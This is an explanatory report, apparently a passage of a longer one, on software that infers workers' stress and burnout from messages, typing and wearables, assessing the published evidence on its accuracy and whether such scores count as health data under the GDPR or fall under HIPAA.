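# Predicting workers' stress and mental health from their data: what the GDPR and HIPAA allow

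## The systems, the people involved and the two laws

Workplace stress-prediction software estimates a worker's mental state from data the worker produces on the job, such as chat messages, e-mails, typing, calendar entries or wristband readings. Its output is a health inference, an estimate of a person's physical or mental health that software draws from other data. The most common health inference at work is the stress score, a number or label that a model gives a worker for stress, burnout or a similar state, such as "stress: 71 out of 100" or "high burnout risk". The software produces this score without a doctor examining the worker, who may not have told anyone about their health.

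In the European Union, the main law on such software is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018 and covers nearly all use of personal data, including at work. In the United States, people usually think first of HIPAA, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996, whose privacy and security rules bind health care providers, health plans and their contractors. The two laws are designed so differently that the GDPR can closely regulate a score in Milan that HIPAA would not cover in Ohio.

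### What the software does and who takes part

Employers already collect most of the inputs for other reasons. They track keystrokes per minute, the length and content of phone calls, and the tone and pitch of conversations with customers, according to Scientific American's *Bosses are using AI to spy on employees' productivity*. Some also use wearable sensors. *Digital Surveillance of Workers*, by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, describes devices that record heart rate and blood pressure in offices, warehouses and health care.

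To turn such data into a score, developers typically start with a group of people who agree to have their messages and typing recorded and to fill in a stress questionnaire. They then fit a model that links patterns in the recordings (longer pauses between keys, more deletions, messages late at night) to the questionnaire answers. When a new worker's data shows the same patterns, the software gives the score that went with them in the original group. That score is a statistical guess, and a neat dashboard is no indication of how often it is right.

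One score can involve several parties. The worker supplies the data, usually just by doing the job. The manager assigns the work and often writes the appraisal, so it matters a good deal whether the manager sees the score. The employer, the company itself, buys the software and is responsible for its use, while a software vendor builds the model and often runs it on its own servers. European workplaces may also have an occupational physician, a doctor responsible for workers' health who owes them confidentiality, even towards the employer. In Italy, for instance, this doctor tells the employer whether a worker is fit for the job but doesn't disclose the diagnosis. In the United States the health plan matters more, because most Americans of working age get their health insurance through an employer.

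Researchers at Vanderbilt, Northeastern and Berkeley found that some of the most common monitoring programs had shared workers' names, e-mail addresses and other personal data with outside data brokers and technology companies without clearly disclosing it, according to ABC News' *As workplace surveillance grows, experts say it's good to know the ways* (2026). The researchers logged 121 instances across nine platforms, with Meta among the recipients, according to Fortune's *Your boss's monitoring app didn't just watch you* (2026). Names and e-mail addresses are less sensitive than a stress score, but a score stored on the same servers could be shared in the same way.

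### One firm and three versions of its tool

Suppose an American firm employs 1,000 people across its head office in Ohio and its offices in Milan, Berlin and California. It rents a tool from a software vendor. The tool reads the messages workers send on the company's chat system and tracks the rhythm of their typing on company laptops. Every Monday, it gives each worker a stress score from 0 to 100 for the previous week. The firm sponsors health insurance for its American staff and has an occupational physician for each European office.

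The vendor sells the tool in three versions. They collect the same data and use the same model, and differ only in who sees the result.

- In the **manager version**, each manager sees the individual score of everyone on the team.
- In the **worker-only version**, the worker alone sees the score, perhaps with a suggestion to take a break or talk to someone.
- In the **group version**, the employer gets a group report, which is a summary of stress scores for a set of workers that shows no individual scores. It might put the average for the Berlin sales department at 64, up from 51 a month earlier.

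The manager version is the most obviously dangerous. A manager who has seen someone score above 80 for three weeks may hesitate to give that person an important client, and may never say why. The other two versions don't show managers individual scores, but the vendor's servers still hold a score for each of the 1,000 workers. This matters under the GDPR because collecting the messages and calculating the score are both uses of personal data, regardless of who sees the result.

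### How common monitoring is

Scientific American gives an estimate that the world market for employee-monitoring technology will pass $4 billion in 2026, with large North American companies doing much of the buying. The best evidence for Europe is AIM-WORK, a survey that the European Commission's research service ran in 2024 and 2025. Its researchers report in Social Europe's *The Algorithmic Workplace* (2025) that 70,316 people across all the member states responded.

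*Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe* (Gonzalez Vazquez et al., 2025) found that employers digitally monitor the working hours of 37% of EU workers, which is the most common practice and the mildest. Monitoring of the data that the example firm's tool uses is less common: 12% of workers said their employer monitors calls or e-mails, and 11% said it monitors keystrokes, screens or document use. The figures are 12% and 10% in Italy. They are slightly lower in Germany, at 11% and 8%, and the researchers suggest that legal restrictions there may be part of the reason. All these figures may be too low, because workers can report only the monitoring they know about, and only about half said their employer had explicitly told them of its practices.

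American figures are much higher. Some 44% of workers told the Pew Research Center that their employer tracks messages on work e-mail or messaging platforms, and 35% that it tracks how they use their work computers, according to Workplace Insight's *Workplace monitoring is a fact of working life in the US*. Pew and the Commission worded their questions differently, which could explain some of the gap but hardly all of it. An OECD survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in the United States, Japan and four EU countries found the same divide, with 55% of the American firms monitoring workers' conversations and communications, against 6% of the European ones. These figures come from *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* (2025), a statement by TUAC, the trade unions' advisory committee to the OECD.

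These figures cover the collection of data and do not show how many employers use it to calculate a stress score. The OECD questionnaire comes closest, with one item on monitoring fatigue or alertness and another on monitoring health and safety. European firms were less likely to use tools that gather health information than tools that track working time or task completion, while in the United States all types were common. *Are You Sure You're Not Being Surveilled At Work?* (Lansing, 2026) discusses *Bossware Comes to California*, a report published in October 2026 by a coalition of research and labour groups. The director of one of those groups said the secret tracking of workers' emotional states was among the most frightening things they had learned. The report draws on the experience of twenty-five workers, so it cannot show how widespread the practice is.

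Monitoring may itself add to the stress that an employer buys such a tool to reduce. A 2022 meta-analysis by the management researcher Daniel Ravid, which combined studies of more than 23,000 people, found that monitoring of any type tended to raise stress at work, Scientific American reports. In the European survey, however, Mariscal de Gante Martin and Villani (2026) found that monitoring digital activity had only modestly negative or neutral associations with job quality, whereas cameras, wearable sensors and GPS were associated with clearly worse conditions. The example firm's tool monitors digital activity, but the survey asked about the monitoring of e-mails and keystrokes, and workers may feel differently about software that uses this data to judge their state of mind.

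### How the two laws differ in design

The GDPR applies to personal data, meaning any information about an identified or identifiable person, largely regardless of who holds it. Employers, software companies, hospitals and football clubs all come under the regulation. The main exception for private individuals covers purely personal or household use. Replacing workers' names with staff numbers still leaves the data personal if someone can connect the numbers to the workers.

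Each holder's duties depend on its role. The firm is the controller, the body that decides why and how to use the data. The vendor is the processor, the body that handles the data on the controller's behalf, as long as it follows the firm's instructions. If the vendor uses the messages for its own purposes, such as selling them to a data broker, it becomes a controller for that use and takes on a controller's full responsibility.

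Every use of personal data needs one of the six lawful bases in Article 6 of the GDPR, which include consent, a legal obligation and the controller's legitimate interests. Consent is a shaky basis at work because the party asking for it also controls the worker's pay and prospects. Article 9 forbids the use of special-category data, which includes data about health, unless one of its listed exceptions applies. If a stress score counts as data about health, the firm therefore needs an Article 9 exception as well as a lawful basis. Article 88 also lets member states write more specific rules for employment, so a practice that is lawful in Germany may not be lawful in Italy.

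HIPAA directly binds covered entities, which are health plans, health care clearinghouses (firms that convert billing data between formats) and health care providers that bill electronically. It also binds their business associates, the contractors that handle protected health information (PHI) for them. PHI is identifiable health information that a covered entity or business associate holds, excluding employment records. HIPAA does not directly bind employers as such. It does bind the health insurance plan an employer sponsors, which it calls a group health plan, but it treats the plan as legally separate from the employer.

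Suppose a worker in Milan and a worker in Ohio both score 82 this week, and the score then passes from hand to hand.

| Who holds the score | Milan worker: does the GDPR apply? | Ohio worker: does HIPAA apply? |
|---|---|---|
| The employer, including the manager | Yes | No |
| The vendor, working for the employer | Yes | No |
| A doctor or clinic treating the worker | Yes | Yes, if the provider bills electronically |
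| A health plan | Yes | Yes |
| A vendor working for the health plan | Yes | Yes, as a business associate |

The same vendor can appear twice in the right-hand column with opposite answers. If the firm hires it, HIPAA does not cover the score. If the health plan hires it to run a wellbeing programme for members, the same score from the same software can fall under HIPAA's rules on privacy, security and breach notification. The GDPR covers the Milan worker's score in both cases, though the holder's duties depend on its role.

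The two legal systems also start from opposite defaults. Under the GDPR, a company needs a legal ground before it collects workers' data. A private employer in the United States may generally collect whatever no law forbids. Where HIPAA doesn't apply, the limits come mainly from the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA), which restricts medical examinations and disability-related questions at work, and from state laws. Federal privacy law adds little. Biometric Update's *Digital surveillance tools are reshaping workplace privacy, GAO warns* reported that the Government Accountability Office found its protections narrow and that they don't cover most forms of digital monitoring.

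### When the GDPR reaches an American company

The GDPR can apply to the firm even though its head office is in Ohio. Article 3 sets out when the regulation applies, and two of its grounds are relevant to an American employer.

The first is an establishment in the EU. The GDPR covers any use of personal data "in the context of the activities" of such an establishment, even if the computers are in Ohio. An establishment is any stable arrangement through which the company carries on real activity. It can be a branch or a subsidiary, so the Milan and Berlin offices clearly qualify. When the firm scores the people who work there, it does so in the context of those offices' activities, so the GDPR applies to all three versions of the tool.

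The second route covers companies with no establishment in the EU if they offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. Employing someone is not offering them a service, so the relevant test for employers is monitoring. A Californian start-up with no European office might employ one engineer who works from her flat in Lisbon. Calculating a weekly score from her typing would be monitoring her behaviour on any ordinary reading, and the regulation's preamble mentions profiling to analyse or predict a person's behaviour or attitudes. The start-up would also have to appoint a representative in the EU under Article 27, because the exemption for occasional processing does not cover a weekly score.

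Nationality plays no part in either route. The GDPR protects an American on the Berlin payroll but ordinarily not an Italian citizen who works in the Ohio office. If the Berlin office took over running the tool for the whole company, the regulation could also cover the Ohio and California workers' scores, because the firm might then be using them in the context of a European establishment. A European vendor must meet a processor's duties under the GDPR for all the data it handles, including American data, but EU regulators take the view that hiring such a vendor does not by itself make the customer subject to the regulation.

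## Checking what the model measures and how often it is right

Suppose the example firm's tool gives a worker in Berlin a stress score of 82. Whether the firm may use that score depends partly on what it measures and how often it is wrong, and a single accuracy figure from a sales presentation doesn't establish either. Both matter because the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate, and a firm would struggle to show that a tool is necessary if it barely works.

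### From keystrokes to a score

Developers first reduce volunteers' raw recordings to features, which are numbers that summarise the recordings, such as the average pause between keystrokes. They then fit a model to predict the volunteers' questionnaire answers, called labels, from these features.

*TrustmeWatcher* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes each step for a tool developed with data from 17 knowledge workers. The software recorded which applications the workers used and how they used the keyboard and mouse. It calculated 25 features from the previous hour, day and week, including the share of time in each type of application and how fragmented the person's focus was. During the day, the workers rated their mood, tiredness, stress and six other things on seven-point scales. The model estimates some of these ratings from computer activity alone, and a dashboard shows each estimate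 as low, moderate or high. The stress scale runs from 0 to 6, with 6 as the calmest, so an estimate of 1.9 would appear as high stress and 2.0 as moderate.

Other tools use other inputs, and every input has innocent explanations.

| Input | Typical features | Another cause of the same pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | Negative words, phrases about exhaustion | Sarcasm or a blunt writing style |
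| Typing and mouse | Pauses, corrections, cursor speed | A new keyboard or a sore wrist |
| Calendar | Hours in meetings, work in the evening | A product launch |
| Voice | Pitch, speed, pauses | A cold |
| Heart rate | Resting rate, variation between beats | Coffee, exercise or pregnancy |

Much can go wrong when a model's features come from text. In *BurnRiSc*, Sanko, Tian and Guizani (2026) estimate burnout risk among open-source programmers from their public activity. They wrote 30 phrases typical of exhaustion, such as "running on empty", and 30 typical of disengagement, then used a language model to measure how closely each sentence a programmer wrote resembled them. When they checked a sample of 90 messages by hand, only about two-thirds of those with high scores were real matches, and sarcasm was the most common cause of false matches. They also note that general-purpose sentiment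 software treats "kill" and "execute" as negative, although programmers use both as neutral technical terms. A more capable language model might well handle sarcasm and jargon better, but it would still need a trustworthy label for burnout.

A model's most useful input may describe the job more than the worker. In a study of doctors described by Stanford Graduate School of Business, the best predictor of a doctor's burnout score was the number of automated messages the doctor received. An employer could respond by cutting these messages, without scoring anyone.

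### Why a questionnaire answer is not a diagnosis

A stress or burnout questionnaire records how people say they have felt. The Shirom-Melamed Burnout Measure, for instance, has 14 questions about how often a person had certain feelings in the past 30 days, with answers from 1 (almost never) to 7 (almost always). A diagnosis is a clinician's judgement, usually made after talking to the patient and considering other explanations for the symptoms, such as an underactive thyroid. Depression questionnaires don't give a diagnosis either. They are screening tools, and a high score is normally a reason to see a clinician.

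Burnout is not an agreed medical condition. The World Health Organization's classification of diseases, ICD-11, lists it as an occupational phenomenon. Researchers therefore have to choose which scores count as "high". *Identifying Burnout in Pediatric Clinicians Using Wearable Biometric Data* (Ayres, Quaye and colleagues, 2026) used the median of its own sample because no universally accepted clinical cut-off exists. On any one scale, that method puts about half the staff in the higher-risk group, however healthy or exhausted they all are. *Climbing the ladder* (Dei Rossi, Marzorati and colleagues, 2026) used published cut-offs instead, but the average score for physical fatigue was 3.56 and the cut-off was 3.5, so a worker in the "high" group could be about as tired as the average colleague.

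These choices greatly affect how common burnout appears to be. *Using Natural Language Processing to find Indication for Burnout with Text Classification* (Kurpicz-Briki, Merhbene and colleagues, 2024) reports estimates among physicians ranging from 0% to 80.5% and attributes this range to the variety of measurement methods.

People also don't always answer accurately. Kallio, Kinnula and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From 3 Longitudinal Sensor-Based Human Behavior Assessment Field Studies*, point out that participants may be unaware of their own state or answer in a way that makes them look good. A worker who suspects that the boss will see the answers has a further reason to report feeling fine, so a model fitted to such answers predicts what workers are willing to admit.

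The Berlin worker's score of 82 therefore means, at most, that people with similar data tended to report high stress. Whether the law treats such an estimate as health data is a separate question.

### Results on real workers

Much early research took place in laboratories. In 2023, researchers at ETH Zurich observed 90 people doing realistic office tasks, as The Star's *Swiss researchers use typing, mouse clicks to detect office stress* (2023) reported. Their paper, *An interpretable machine learning approach to multimodal stress detection*, found that mouse and keyboard data may reveal office stress better than heart rate variability. The best models reached an F1 score of 0.625 for perceived stress. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of true cases that a model detects with the share of its alarms that are correct.

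Other studies of mouse movement gave conflicting results. *Tracking stress via the computer mouse?* describes one experiment with 53 people that found no systematic difference between high and low stress in 24 measures of mouse use. Another experiment in the same paper, with 49 people, found a difference in signs of muscle stiffness. Field research on employees was scarce. Of the four employee studies in the review *Digital Phenotyping for Stress, Anxiety, and Mild Depression*, three used data from Tesserae, a large American project that tracked office workers through phones and wearable devices.

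More recent studies have followed people through their normal working days. *One does not fit all* (Naegelin, Weibel and colleagues, 2025) applied the ETH laboratory approach in real offices. Dei Rossi's team gave smartwatches to workers in Italy and Switzerland, and Ayres's team gave them to staff at a children's hospital system in Kansas City.

| Study | Workers and period | Who was in the test | Result |
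|---|---|---|---|
| *One does not fit all*, general model | 36 office employees, 8 weeks | People outside the training data | Rank correlation 0.08 |
| *One does not fit all*, personal models | The same 36 | The same person at other times | Rank correlation 0.19 to 0.30 |
| Dei Rossi and colleagues | 239 office and production workers, 9 months; 129 had usable data | People outside the training data | AUC 0.66 for physical fatigue, 0.67 for cognitive weariness, 0.56 for emotional exhaustion |
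| Yu and colleagues | 17 knowledge workers, 10 to 28 workdays each | The same people on later days | Mean squared error 0.78, against 0.85 for guessing each person's own average |
| Ayres and colleagues | 41 paediatric clinicians, 3 months | Repeated splits of the same 41, with no separate test group | AUC 0.88 |

A rank correlation is 1 if the model puts stress levels in exactly the right order and 0 if its order is unrelated to the real one, so 0.08 is very poor. AUC is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen high-burnout worker above a randomly chosen low-burnout one, and random guessing would give 0.5.

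The smartwatch study in Italy and Switzerland is probably the best guide to what an employer could expect from a wristband, because it was fairly large and tested the model on people left out of the training data. Its results for fatigue and weariness were modest. For emotional exhaustion, close to what most people mean by burnout, the model did not do significantly better than guessing. When Dei Rossi and colleagues tried to predict questionnaire scores, their models were hardly more accurate than predicting the average score for everyone. They also received only 28% of the questionnaire responses they expected, and workers who stop answering may differ from those who continue.

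Taking square roots converts the errors reported by Yu and colleagues into points on the 0-to-6 scale. Their model typically missed by about 0.88 points, while a guess based on the person's usual answers missed by about 0.92, so recording computer activity improved the estimate by a few hundredths of a point.

The Kansas City figure looks far better, but there are good reasons to doubt it would hold elsewhere. Ayres and colleagues had 756 features for 41 people. They kept the 122 that differed between the higher-risk and lower-risk groups at a lenient statistical threshold, which about 76 would be expected to pass by chance. They appear to have selected these features using data from all 41 people, including those on whom they then tested the model. Only nine people were in the lower-risk group, and all nine worked in urgent care, while all 17 hospital-medicine clinicians were in the higher-risk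 group, so the watch data may reflect the difference between two kinds of shift. The researchers call the results preliminary and warn that they may overestimate performance in other populations.

### Why results fall with new people

Published accuracies are often much higher than the ones in the table. *Machine learning-based detection of workplace stress using wearable and multimodal data* (Pareja Bernal, Ben Souissi and Golz, 2026) reviews 19 workplace studies, with reported accuracies of up to 99%. But nine of the 12 studies whose sample sizes it lists had fewer than 30 participants.

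With so few people, the measured accuracy depends heavily on how the model is tested. If a developer shuffles all the readings and sets a fifth of them aside for the test, readings from the same person end up in both the training data and the test data, and the model can do well by recognising the person. This works because each person's burnout scores are fairly stable. In the data from Dei Rossi and colleagues, between 65% and 71% of the variation in scores was between people, and the rest came from changes within the same person over time. To show how well the model would work for an employer, the test should use people whose readings were all left out of the training data, since the example firm's 1,000 workers will all be new to the vendor's model.

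Normal behavior also differs between workers, so a typing speed that suggests strain in one may be ordinary for another. Personal models account for this, and in *One does not fit all* they did clearly better than the general model, though the upper figure of 0.30 came after the researchers had picked the best combination of model and inputs. But a personal model requires each worker to report their stress regularly for weeks, which the software was supposed to make unnecessary. Sanko and colleagues compared programmers only with their own past, but they required three years of history for each one.

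Accuracy also falls when a model moves from the laboratory to an office, where stress and calm are harder to separate. In a laboratory, researchers create the stress, so they know exactly when it starts and can compare it with a calm period. Under these conditions, a model using the dataset in *Stress Detection from Multimodal Wearable Sensor Data* (2025) told stress from a neutral baseline with 89% accuracy.

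Text models have the same difficulty. Kurpicz-Briki and colleagues trained a classifier on German-language blogs, articles and interviews about burnout. It scored high in training but did poorly on free-text answers from a real survey in which people had also filled in a burnout questionnaire. Adding phrases based on a clinical list of symptoms improved it considerably. But the survey respondents were answering open questions that the researchers had written for the purpose, and ordinary work chat, such as messages about invoices, differs even more from the text the classifier was trained on.

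A large number of readings does not make up for a small number of people. *Stress Monitoring in Healthcare* (2025) reports an F1 score of 93.7% from 11.5 million readings, but those readings came from only 15 nurses. It also reports that performance fell by 8% a month and that the system produced 6.2 false alerts per 12-hour shift. Labels are scarcer than readings, too. A public dataset on 15 nurses contains 1,250 hours of recordings, but *Human Heterogeneity Invariant Stress Sensing* (2025) could use only about 172 of those hours because the rest had no stress labels.

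Research participants are volunteers. In the seven-week field study *Computer Mouse Movements as an Indicator of Work Stress*, a large European technology company invited 496 employees, and 71 took part. An employer that uses a tool on everyone will also score the kind of people who declined, and nobody knows how well the model works on them.

### What a demonstration on a public dataset can prove

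Someone with some programming experience can build a burnout predictor in an afternoon, and some of these predictors appear accurate. In *Support Vector Machine-Based Burnout Risk Prediction with an Interactive Interface*, Teodosio, Lira and colleagues (2025) used a public table of 22,750 employee records from the data-competition website Kaggle. Their best model had an R² of 0.84, meaning it accounted for 84% of the variation in the "burn rate" column, which contains scores from 0 to 1. They put the model online with sliders so that managers and HR staff could enter an employee's details and get a risk estimate.

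One of those sliders is a mental fatigue score, which has a correlation of 0.94 with the burn rate. Squaring that gives 0.88, so the fatigue score alone explains about 88% of the variation in burn rate, roughly as much as the whole model does. The prediction therefore adds almost nothing if a manager already has a reliable fatigue score for an employee. Without one, the manager has to guess where to set the slider.

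The demonstration shows that some columns in this table predict another column, and that a working interface is easy to build. It also allows a fair comparison of the algorithms, which scored within about 0.01 of each other. It cannot show that the burn rate matches burnout as a clinician or even a standard questionnaire would measure it, because the paper does not explain who assigned the rates or how. It also does not test whether messages or typing predict anything, because the table contains neither. If a vendor offers this kind of evidence, the firm still does not know how the tool would perform on its own staff.

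### How many flagged workers have the condition

Even a tool with respectable error rates can be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose that 100 of the example firm's 1,000 workers have the condition the tool looks for, and that the tool catches 75% of those who have it (its sensitivity) and clears 80% of those who don't (its specificity). The tool would flag 75 workers who have the condition and 180 who don't, so about 71% of its flags would be wrong.

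The tool then correctly flags 75 of the 100 workers who have the condition and misses 25. Of the other 900 workers, it clears 720 and wrongly flags 180. Of the 255 people it flags, 75, or 29%, have the condition.

These figures are illustrative and rather generous. A tool with these error rates would normally have an AUC of about 0.78 or more, higher than any Dei Rossi and colleagues achieved.

The share of correct flags depends heavily on how common the condition is, even though the tool itself stays the same.

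| Workers with the condition | Correct flags | False flags | All flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (5%) | 37.5 | 190 | 227.5 | 16% |
| 100 (10%) | 75 | 180 | 255 | 29% |
| 200 (20%) | 150 | 160 | 310 | 48% |

All of these rates are realistic for some definition of burnout. Kurpicz-Briki and colleagues cite a Swiss meta-analysis that put severe burnout at 4% and burnout in general at 18%. Some professions have far higher rates. *Passive AI Detection of Stress and Burnout Among Frontline Workers* gives 35% to 54% for US nurses and physicians. A vendor that tested its tool on hospital staff could therefore truthfully report that most flags were correct, even though the same tool could be wrong about most of the people it flags in an accounts department.

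Overall accuracy does not show this problem. In the 10% case, the tool is right about 795 of the 1,000 workers, or almost 80%, but a program that flagged nobody would be right about 900. ESMT Berlin's *HR teams can (and should) use AI to predict employee burnout* describes a study that predicted burnout risk from e-mail traffic at one medium-sized organisation with an accuracy of over 80%. A reader cannot tell whether that is good without knowing how many of the organisation's employees were at risk.

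The example firm's tool also produces a new score every Monday. If each week's errors were independent of the last, a healthy worker would have a 59% chance of being wrongly flagged at least once in four weeks. But the errors probably repeat, because the same habits cause them each week. The tool would then flag some healthy workers nearly every week and others almost never.

### Error rates that differ between groups

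There is little direct evidence on which workers would get those repeated false flags. Dei Rossi and colleagues had a mixed sample, but their main results combine men with women and office staff with production workers. In the study by Ayres and colleagues, 33 of the 41 clinicians were women and 35 were white, and the researchers say they could not separate demographic effects.

Indirect evidence gives some cause for concern about unequal errors. Pareja Bernal and colleagues warn of cultural and occupational bias because the studies they reviewed covered only nine distinct professions and came from a small number of countries. Language is another likely source of unequal errors. According to a survey that Kurpicz-Briki and colleagues cite, 81% of papers on detecting mental health problems from text used English. The example firm's tool would have to handle Italian in Milan and German in Berlin,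 as well as the English of people who learned it as adults and may write short, flat sentences simply because of that. Typing features could similarly cause a model to wrongly flag someone with arthritis, and a model that treats evening work as a warning sign could wrongly flag a parent who logs back on after the children are in bed.

An overall error rate can hide differences like these. In the earlier example, the tool wrongly flagged 180 of 900 healthy workers. If 200 of those 900 write in a second language, the tool might have wrongly flagged 80 of them and 100 of the other 700. It would still clear 80% of healthy workers overall, but its false-alarm rate would be 40% for second-language writers and about 14% for the rest.

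To find such a gap, the vendor would have to report missed cases and false alarms separately for each group, with enough people in each group for the figures to be reliable. The lower-risk group in Kansas City had only nine clinicians, so a single wrong result changes the false-alarm rate by 11 percentage points. Dividing the nine by sex, age or first language would make the groups even smaller.

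## Deciding whether a stress score is health data under the GDPR

Article 9 of the GDPR bans the use of health data unless a listed exception applies. The example firm's stress scores very probably count as health data, and if they do, its task in Milan and Berlin is much harder. The messages and keystrokes behind the scores are harder to classify, and lawyers disagree about how far the definition of health data should extend to them.

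### The definition, applied to inputs and outputs

Under Article 4(15), data concerning health are personal data about someone's physical or mental health, including data on the health care they receive, that "reveal information about his or her health status". Recital 35, a paragraph of the preamble that courts use to interpret the articles, adds that the information may concern past, current or future health. Its examples include a disease, a disability, "disease risk" and a person's "physiological or biomedical state", whatever the source of the information.

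The information therefore doesn't have to come from a doctor, and it can be a forecast rather than a diagnosis. The definition also refers to health status, not illness. *Mental data protection and the GDPR* (Ienca and Malgieri, 2022) concludes that even information showing that someone has no mental disorder can be health data.

On the wording alone, the tool's possible inputs and outputs come out differently.

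| Item | What it shows by itself | Health data? |
|---|---|---|
| Message: "Can you resend the invoice?" | Nothing about health | No |
| Message: "Back from the clinic, still dizzy" | A symptom and a medical visit | Yes |
| Typing rhythm | Speed, pauses and corrections | Unclear, because someone has to interpret it |
| Heart rate | A physiological state | Yes, in most cases |
| "Stress: 7 out of 10" | A claim about a mental state | Probably, if stress is part of mental health |
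| "High burnout risk" | A claim about future mental health | Almost certainly |

Typing rhythm could also come under Article 9 as biometric data, because software can recognise people by the way they type. But the article covers biometric data only when it is used "for the purpose of uniquely identifying" someone, and the firm already knows who has logged in. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), reads that phrase more widely. Its *What is special category data?* says that using biometric data to learn something about a person is likely to count as identifying them. The same guidance gives data from fitness trackers as an example of health data. The guidance doesn't bind the Italian or German authorities, although the UK's definition of health data still has the same wording as the EU's.

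### What the Court of Justice has decided

National courts must follow the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) when it interprets the GDPR. In several of its recent cases, the sensitive fact was not in the data and would have had to be inferred.

The CJEU's *Case C-184/20 Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022), usually known as OT, concerned a Lithuanian law that required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests. The national ethics commission published most of each declaration online, including details of a named spouse or partner. OT was sanctioned for failing to file a declaration, according to Inside Privacy's *Special category data by inference*. Readers may be able to deduce a declarant's sexual orientation from a spouse's name, even though the name is not sensitive in itself.

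The CJEU has held that publishing data that indirectly disclose someone's sexual orientation comes under Article 9. There was a respectable argument against this, because Article 9 refers to data "revealing" political opinions or ethnic origin but to data "concerning" health or sexual orientation, and "concerning" suggests a more direct link. The Court rejected the distinction, partly because the definition of health data itself uses the word "reveal". Since the Court relied on that definition, its reasoning clearly extends to health.

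*Meta Platforms* (C-252/21), decided in July 2023, began with a decision of the German competition authority against Facebook. The company collected data about users' visits to other websites and apps and linked that data to their accounts. Visits to a forum for people with depression, for instance, could suggest something about a user's health. The CJEU held that Article 9 applies if the processing allows someone to learn sensitive information about any person, even if the information is wrong or the company was not looking for it. The Court left it to the German judges to check whether Facebook's data made this possible.

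Under the same judgment, if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them at the time of collection, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under the prohibition. This is a problem for the example firm's tool, which reads every message on the chat system, because some employees will mention a migraine or a hospital appointment.

In the CJEU's *Case C‑21/23* (2024), known as Lindenapotheke, a German pharmacy of that name used Amazon to sell medicines that need no prescription but that only pharmacies may sell. Customers entered their name, delivery address and details of the medicine. A rival pharmacist sued, arguing that customers had to be able to consent before the pharmacy used their health data. The German court that referred the case was unsure whether the orders were health data, since customers might be buying for somebody else.

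Bird & Bird's *Feeling unwell after the CJEU's Lindenapotheke decision* notes that the judges departed from the view of the Advocate General, who advises the Court before it decides. The judges held that the orders are health data even if there is only "a certain degree of probability" that the medicine is for the customer. It is enough that the data can reveal something about health through "an intellectual operation involving collation or deduction".

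A stress model makes this kind of deduction when it links a typing pattern to a probable state of mind. The example firm is also in a weaker position than the pharmacist, because it pays a vendor to draw the conclusion, while the pharmacist merely held data from which someone could have drawn a conclusion about a customer's health.

A more recent judgment shows that the definition has limits. In the CJEU's *Case C-474/24* (2026), four Austrian athletes objected to the online publication of their doping bans. According to ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026), the Court held that the mere fact of a doping violation and a ban is not, in principle, health data, because nobody can deduce anything about the athlete's health from it. Naming the substance can change this, for example if an athlete took it for a medical condition without applying for an exemption. By the same reasoning,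 a record that a worker sent 40 e-mails on Tuesday is not health data on its own.

### Whether purpose or certainty should matter

On the broad reading of these judgments, any data from which someone could infer something about health are health data. One objection is that this could cover almost any record of human behaviour. Researchers have linked typing, mouse movements and e-mail traffic to stress or burnout, so an ordinary keystroke log might count as health data simply because models that infer stress from typing exist, even if the company keeping the log has never bought one. In these cases the Court did not say how reliable an inference must be, or how easy it must be to make.

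CIPL, a think tank within the law firm Hunton that is partly funded by more than 85 companies, makes a version of this objection in *Simplification that Delivers* (2026). It argues that Article 9 should depend on how a company actually uses the data, what it intends and how much harm it risks causing. But it proposes this as a reform, and accepts that the prohibition as the Court currently reads it applies whatever the company intends.

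According to Ienca and Malgieri, Rainey and colleagues argue that Article 9 does not cover data if the company's declared purpose has nothing to do with health or another sensitive subject. Ienca and Malgieri disagree, mainly because the word "revealing" refers to what the data can show in context. The Court of Justice has since confirmed in *Meta Platforms* that the company's aim does not decide whether Article 9 applies.

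The UK regulator has tried two narrower tests. The first, in its older guidance, was how certain the inference was. According to Fox Rothschild's *UK ICO provides guidance on processing sensitive information*, an inference probably counted if an organisation could draw it "with a reasonable degree of certainty". An "educated guess" did not count unless the organisation made it to treat someone differently. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO publishes new guidance on special category data* objected that the line between the two was unclear.

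Another problem with a certainty test is that it treats inaccurate tools more leniently than accurate ones. In the smartwatch study by Dei Rossi and colleagues, the model did not predict emotional exhaustion significantly better than guessing. Under the test, a worker-only app built on that model might have avoided Article 9 because its predictions were so inaccurate, while a more reliable app would have had to comply.

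In April 2024 the ICO stopped treating the certainty of an inference as a relevant factor, though it described this as a clearer explanation of an unchanged policy. It now asks whether an organisation intends to make an inference linked to a special category, or to treat someone differently because of such an inference. If so, the data are special-category data, however confident the organisation is in the inference. For example, a social media post saying that the user is at a place of worship is unlikely to count on its own, but it does once the platform decides to infer the user's religion from it. The ICO's *When can we use special category data in our ADM?*, draft guidance on automated decision-making updated in March 2026, repeats this test.

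The intent test would sensibly leave a keystroke log outside Article 9 if a company keeps it only to investigate security breaches. The example firm's scores would still fall under Article 9, because the tool exists to infer stress. The ICO's guidance expressly includes profiling that infers a person's health condition or risks. The broad and narrow readings therefore differ mostly on raw data that nobody analyses for signs of ill health.

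A change to the GDPR itself could have made more difference. Digital Watch's *The future of EU data protection under the Omnibus Package* describes a leaked draft of the Digital Omnibus, a European Commission package of amendments to EU digital laws. The draft would have limited sensitive data to information that "directly reveals" a sensitive fact, removing the protection for inferences. A vendor could then have argued that typing data don't directly reveal anything about a worker's health, and perhaps that a stress score calculated from them doesn't either.

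Brandstätter (2025) reported in *Simplifying of EU privacy rules leaves sensitive data definition untouched* that the Commission had dropped the idea before publishing its proposal on 19 November 2025, the day of the report. In June 2026, CIPL was still urging EU legislators to narrow Article 9 as part of the package, so the question may come back.

### Whether a wrong score still counts

In the previous section's worked example, the tool flagged 255 of the firm's 1,000 workers, and 180 of them did not have the condition. Those 180 flags can still be health data, because the CJEU held in *Lindenapotheke*, as it had in *Meta Platforms*, that the prohibition applies whether or not the information is correct.

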